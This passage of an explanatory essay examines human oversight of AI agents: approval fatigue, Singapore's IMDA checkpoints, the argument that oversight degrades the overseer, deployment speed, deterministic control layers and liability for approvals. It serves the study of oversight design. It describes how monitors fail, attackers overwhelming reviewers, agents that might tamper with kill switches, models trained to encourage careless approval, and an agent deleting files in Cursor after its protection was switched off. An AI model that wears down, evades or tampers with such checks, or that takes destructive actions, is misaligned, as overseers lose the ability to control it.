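Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) deals with the volume of requests more directly. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI advises organizations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, especially before sensitive actions. It names four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user.

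Article 14 describes what a person must be able to do, whereas IMDA's framework helps an organization decide when to involve a person. The framework is advisory, but it isn't limited to high-risk uses, so it is also relevant to coding agents. Someone who sets an agent's limits, approves its few irreversible actions and reads samples of the rest comes close to what IMDA recommends.

The checkpoints work only when their triggers are recognized. A program can easily tell that a payment exceeds $500, but it needs judgment to tell that an agent is behaving unusually, and a person never sees the behavior it misses. An attacker might also set off the triggers on purpose. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, in a draft on securing agents, lists attacks that overwhelm human overseers as a distinct risk.

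### Building agents around the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that rules like Article 14 rely on human abilities that current agents weaken. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is least prepared when the machine fails.

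Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse because they produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and because the overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. Over time, overseers lose the skills they need to notice mistakes and turn to shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan says.

The damage could then feed back into the agents, because developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident, simplified summaries, which make the next review even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as possible, rather than fully observed.

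The critics want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Before a consequential action, the software might prompt overseers to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" It might also offer several options instead of a single action to accept or reject. To save overseers' attention for these decisions, it would group related actions into one review and automate any checks that don't need human judgment.

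Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and share long-running oversight among several people. Overseers would regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their skills. They would need to have expertise in the task, gain nothing from approving the output, and work without productivity targets that penalize careful review.

Mitchell and colleagues would also measure the oversight. The overseer may have stopped reading if review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if review times stop rising as the agent's work gets more complex. Employers could plant known errors and give overseers who miss one a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge job performance instead.

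One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions while a plan is already running. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that such tools help, but point out that tired people don't read explanations closely and that a confident explanation can mislead them. They also dispute the idea that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that training on careless approvals would produce models that encourage carelessness.

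Anthropic's study of testers supports the claim about short-term fatigue, but the evidence that overseeing agents causes lasting loss of skill is weaker. Much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt their agents more often than newer users do. The proposed features come from several fields of research, and Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested them together on people overseeing agents.

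Their proposal would work only if few requests reached a person. If a question about assumptions lengthens each review from 45 seconds to two minutes, reviewing the 1,200 requests that 100 agents make in an hour takes 40 hours instead of 15. If only ten of those requests need a person, reviewing them takes 20 minutes. Employers would also have to accept less output, and users would have to tolerate features that some evidence suggests they dislike.

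### Deployment at human speed

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a 2026 essay on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, takes the harsher view that an organization shouldn't run an AI system faster than its people can keep up with. People can't work at machine speed, so either deployment slows down or the overseer becomes ceremonial. Its example is a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift. Over eight hours, that leaves about 29 seconds for each.

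The essay argues that companies deploy unreliable systems too quickly and then describe the result as a shortage of oversight. They buy automated reviewers to fill the gap, but these reviewers run on similar models and have the same weaknesses. The essay compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid for the ratings. Each party can point to a clean report, although nobody has checked whether the underlying claims are true.

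According to the essay, companies are unlikely to slow down voluntarily because their competitors won't, so it calls instead for models that are reliable in the first place. But the same reasoning supports a legal limit on speed, since careful companies wouldn't fall behind if the rule bound every competitor. Article 14 may already amount to such a rule for high-risk systems. If a deployer's staff can't effectively oversee an agent at 1,200 requests an hour, running it more slowly is one way to comply.

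The essay's main evidence that no human review can work is that lawyers at the prominent firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed documents citing cases invented by AI. This is weaker evidence than the essay claims, because a lawyer can look up whether a case exists in a few minutes. The incident shows that skilled people skip checks they could have made, which is as much a reason to enforce the checks as to slow the system down.

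For this view to prevail, regulators would need to measure review quality and apply the limit to all competitors, and the harm prevented would have to outweigh the drawbacks of delay. That seems plausible for medical readings or debt notices, but much less so for an agent editing files that a programmer can restore. Delay can also cause harm, a risk the curl project took when it refused vulnerability reports for a month.

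### Limits that don't depend on judgment

Remy Wehrung, who replied to the essay on Futurium, agrees that people can't keep up but thinks slowing down is unrealistic. He wants a control layer, separate from the models, that enforces rules while they run. It would rely on deterministic checks, which always give the same answer for the same input, and on cryptographic proof of where outputs came from. It would also be open source, so that anyone could inspect it and no AI company could control it.

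Wehrung argues against using models as monitors because their makers keep retraining and updating them, so any evaluation is soon partly out of date. He says today's safeguards fail because trust is "inferred rather than proven". A firm limit, such as a program that blocks network access, has advantages over both people and models because it doesn't get tired, can't be persuaded by planted text, and treats the ten-millionth request exactly like the first. IMDA similarly recommends, in its case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, that kill switches run on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with.

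When a rule can be stated exactly, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending files outside the company, firm limits deserve more trust than people or models. This would hold more widely only if people could write most of what matters as exact rules without making agents useless. That is unlikely, because users give vague instructions such as "clean up old branches", and no fixed rule can establish what they meant.

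A month after his reply, Wehrung predicted in the discussion of Phiri's post that companies would use AI agents to monitor compliance and assess whether the conditions for human oversight were met. That may well happen, but oversight would again depend on models.

### The developers' reply

Companies that build agents answer that refusing automated review doesn't lead to careful human review. In responses to a NIST consultation on agent security, Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a central weakness, and Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Users who get too many prompts switch them off, as many Claude Code users have done, so an automated reviewer that misses some dangerous actions is better than no reviewer.

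This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a prompt for every action, and Mitchell and colleagues largely accept it by reserving prompts for decisions that need judgment. It is a weaker reply to the case for slower deployment, because a hospital or bank can forbid its staff to turn off the checks, and the developers chose to offer an off switch. Users' dislike of prompts also doesn't show that the faster alternative is safe enough for hiring or medicine.

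The developers' position holds if users can avoid the checks and the automated reviewer misses fewer dangerous actions than the people it replaces. Anthropic's test of 1,053 people supports the second condition for coding. But missing fewer than a distracted programmer is a modest standard for decisions that affect other people's jobs or health.

### Who is responsible for an approval nobody could judge

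When an approved action goes wrong, the person who clicked "yes" is the easiest to blame. TechDispatch warns organizations against using a human to deflect accountability, and cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of "moral crumple zones". A human operator may take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

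The AI Act's oversight duties fall on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer. A deployer therefore can't meet its duties just by putting an employee's name on each decision. These duties don't settle who is responsible for damage. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other laws that apply alongside the Act, including data protection law and the revised Product Liability Directive. Doctors and lawyers also keep their professional duties when they use AI.

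It is fair to hold an approver responsible for a decision only if they had the information, time and authority to judge it. A lone reviewer who faces 1,200 requests an hour has three seconds for each, so the fault for a missed danger lies mainly with whoever set that workload. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` without seeing the script lacks the information to judge it, so the designer of the prompt bears much of the responsibility. The lawyers who cited invented cases had everything they needed to check them. The user who turned off delete protection in Cursor also made a real choice, though perhaps without understanding how much the agent might delete.

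An ordinary log can't distinguish these cases because it records the same "yes" in all of them. Phiri wants organizations to keep details such as what the approver saw and whether they could still intervene. These details would protect an approver who never had a chance as well as expose one who didn't bother to look. Planted errors would also provide evidence about the employer. If a company's own tests show that its reviewers miss most of the dangerous requests, and it keeps sending them just as many requests to review, it can hardly claim to have relied on their judgment.
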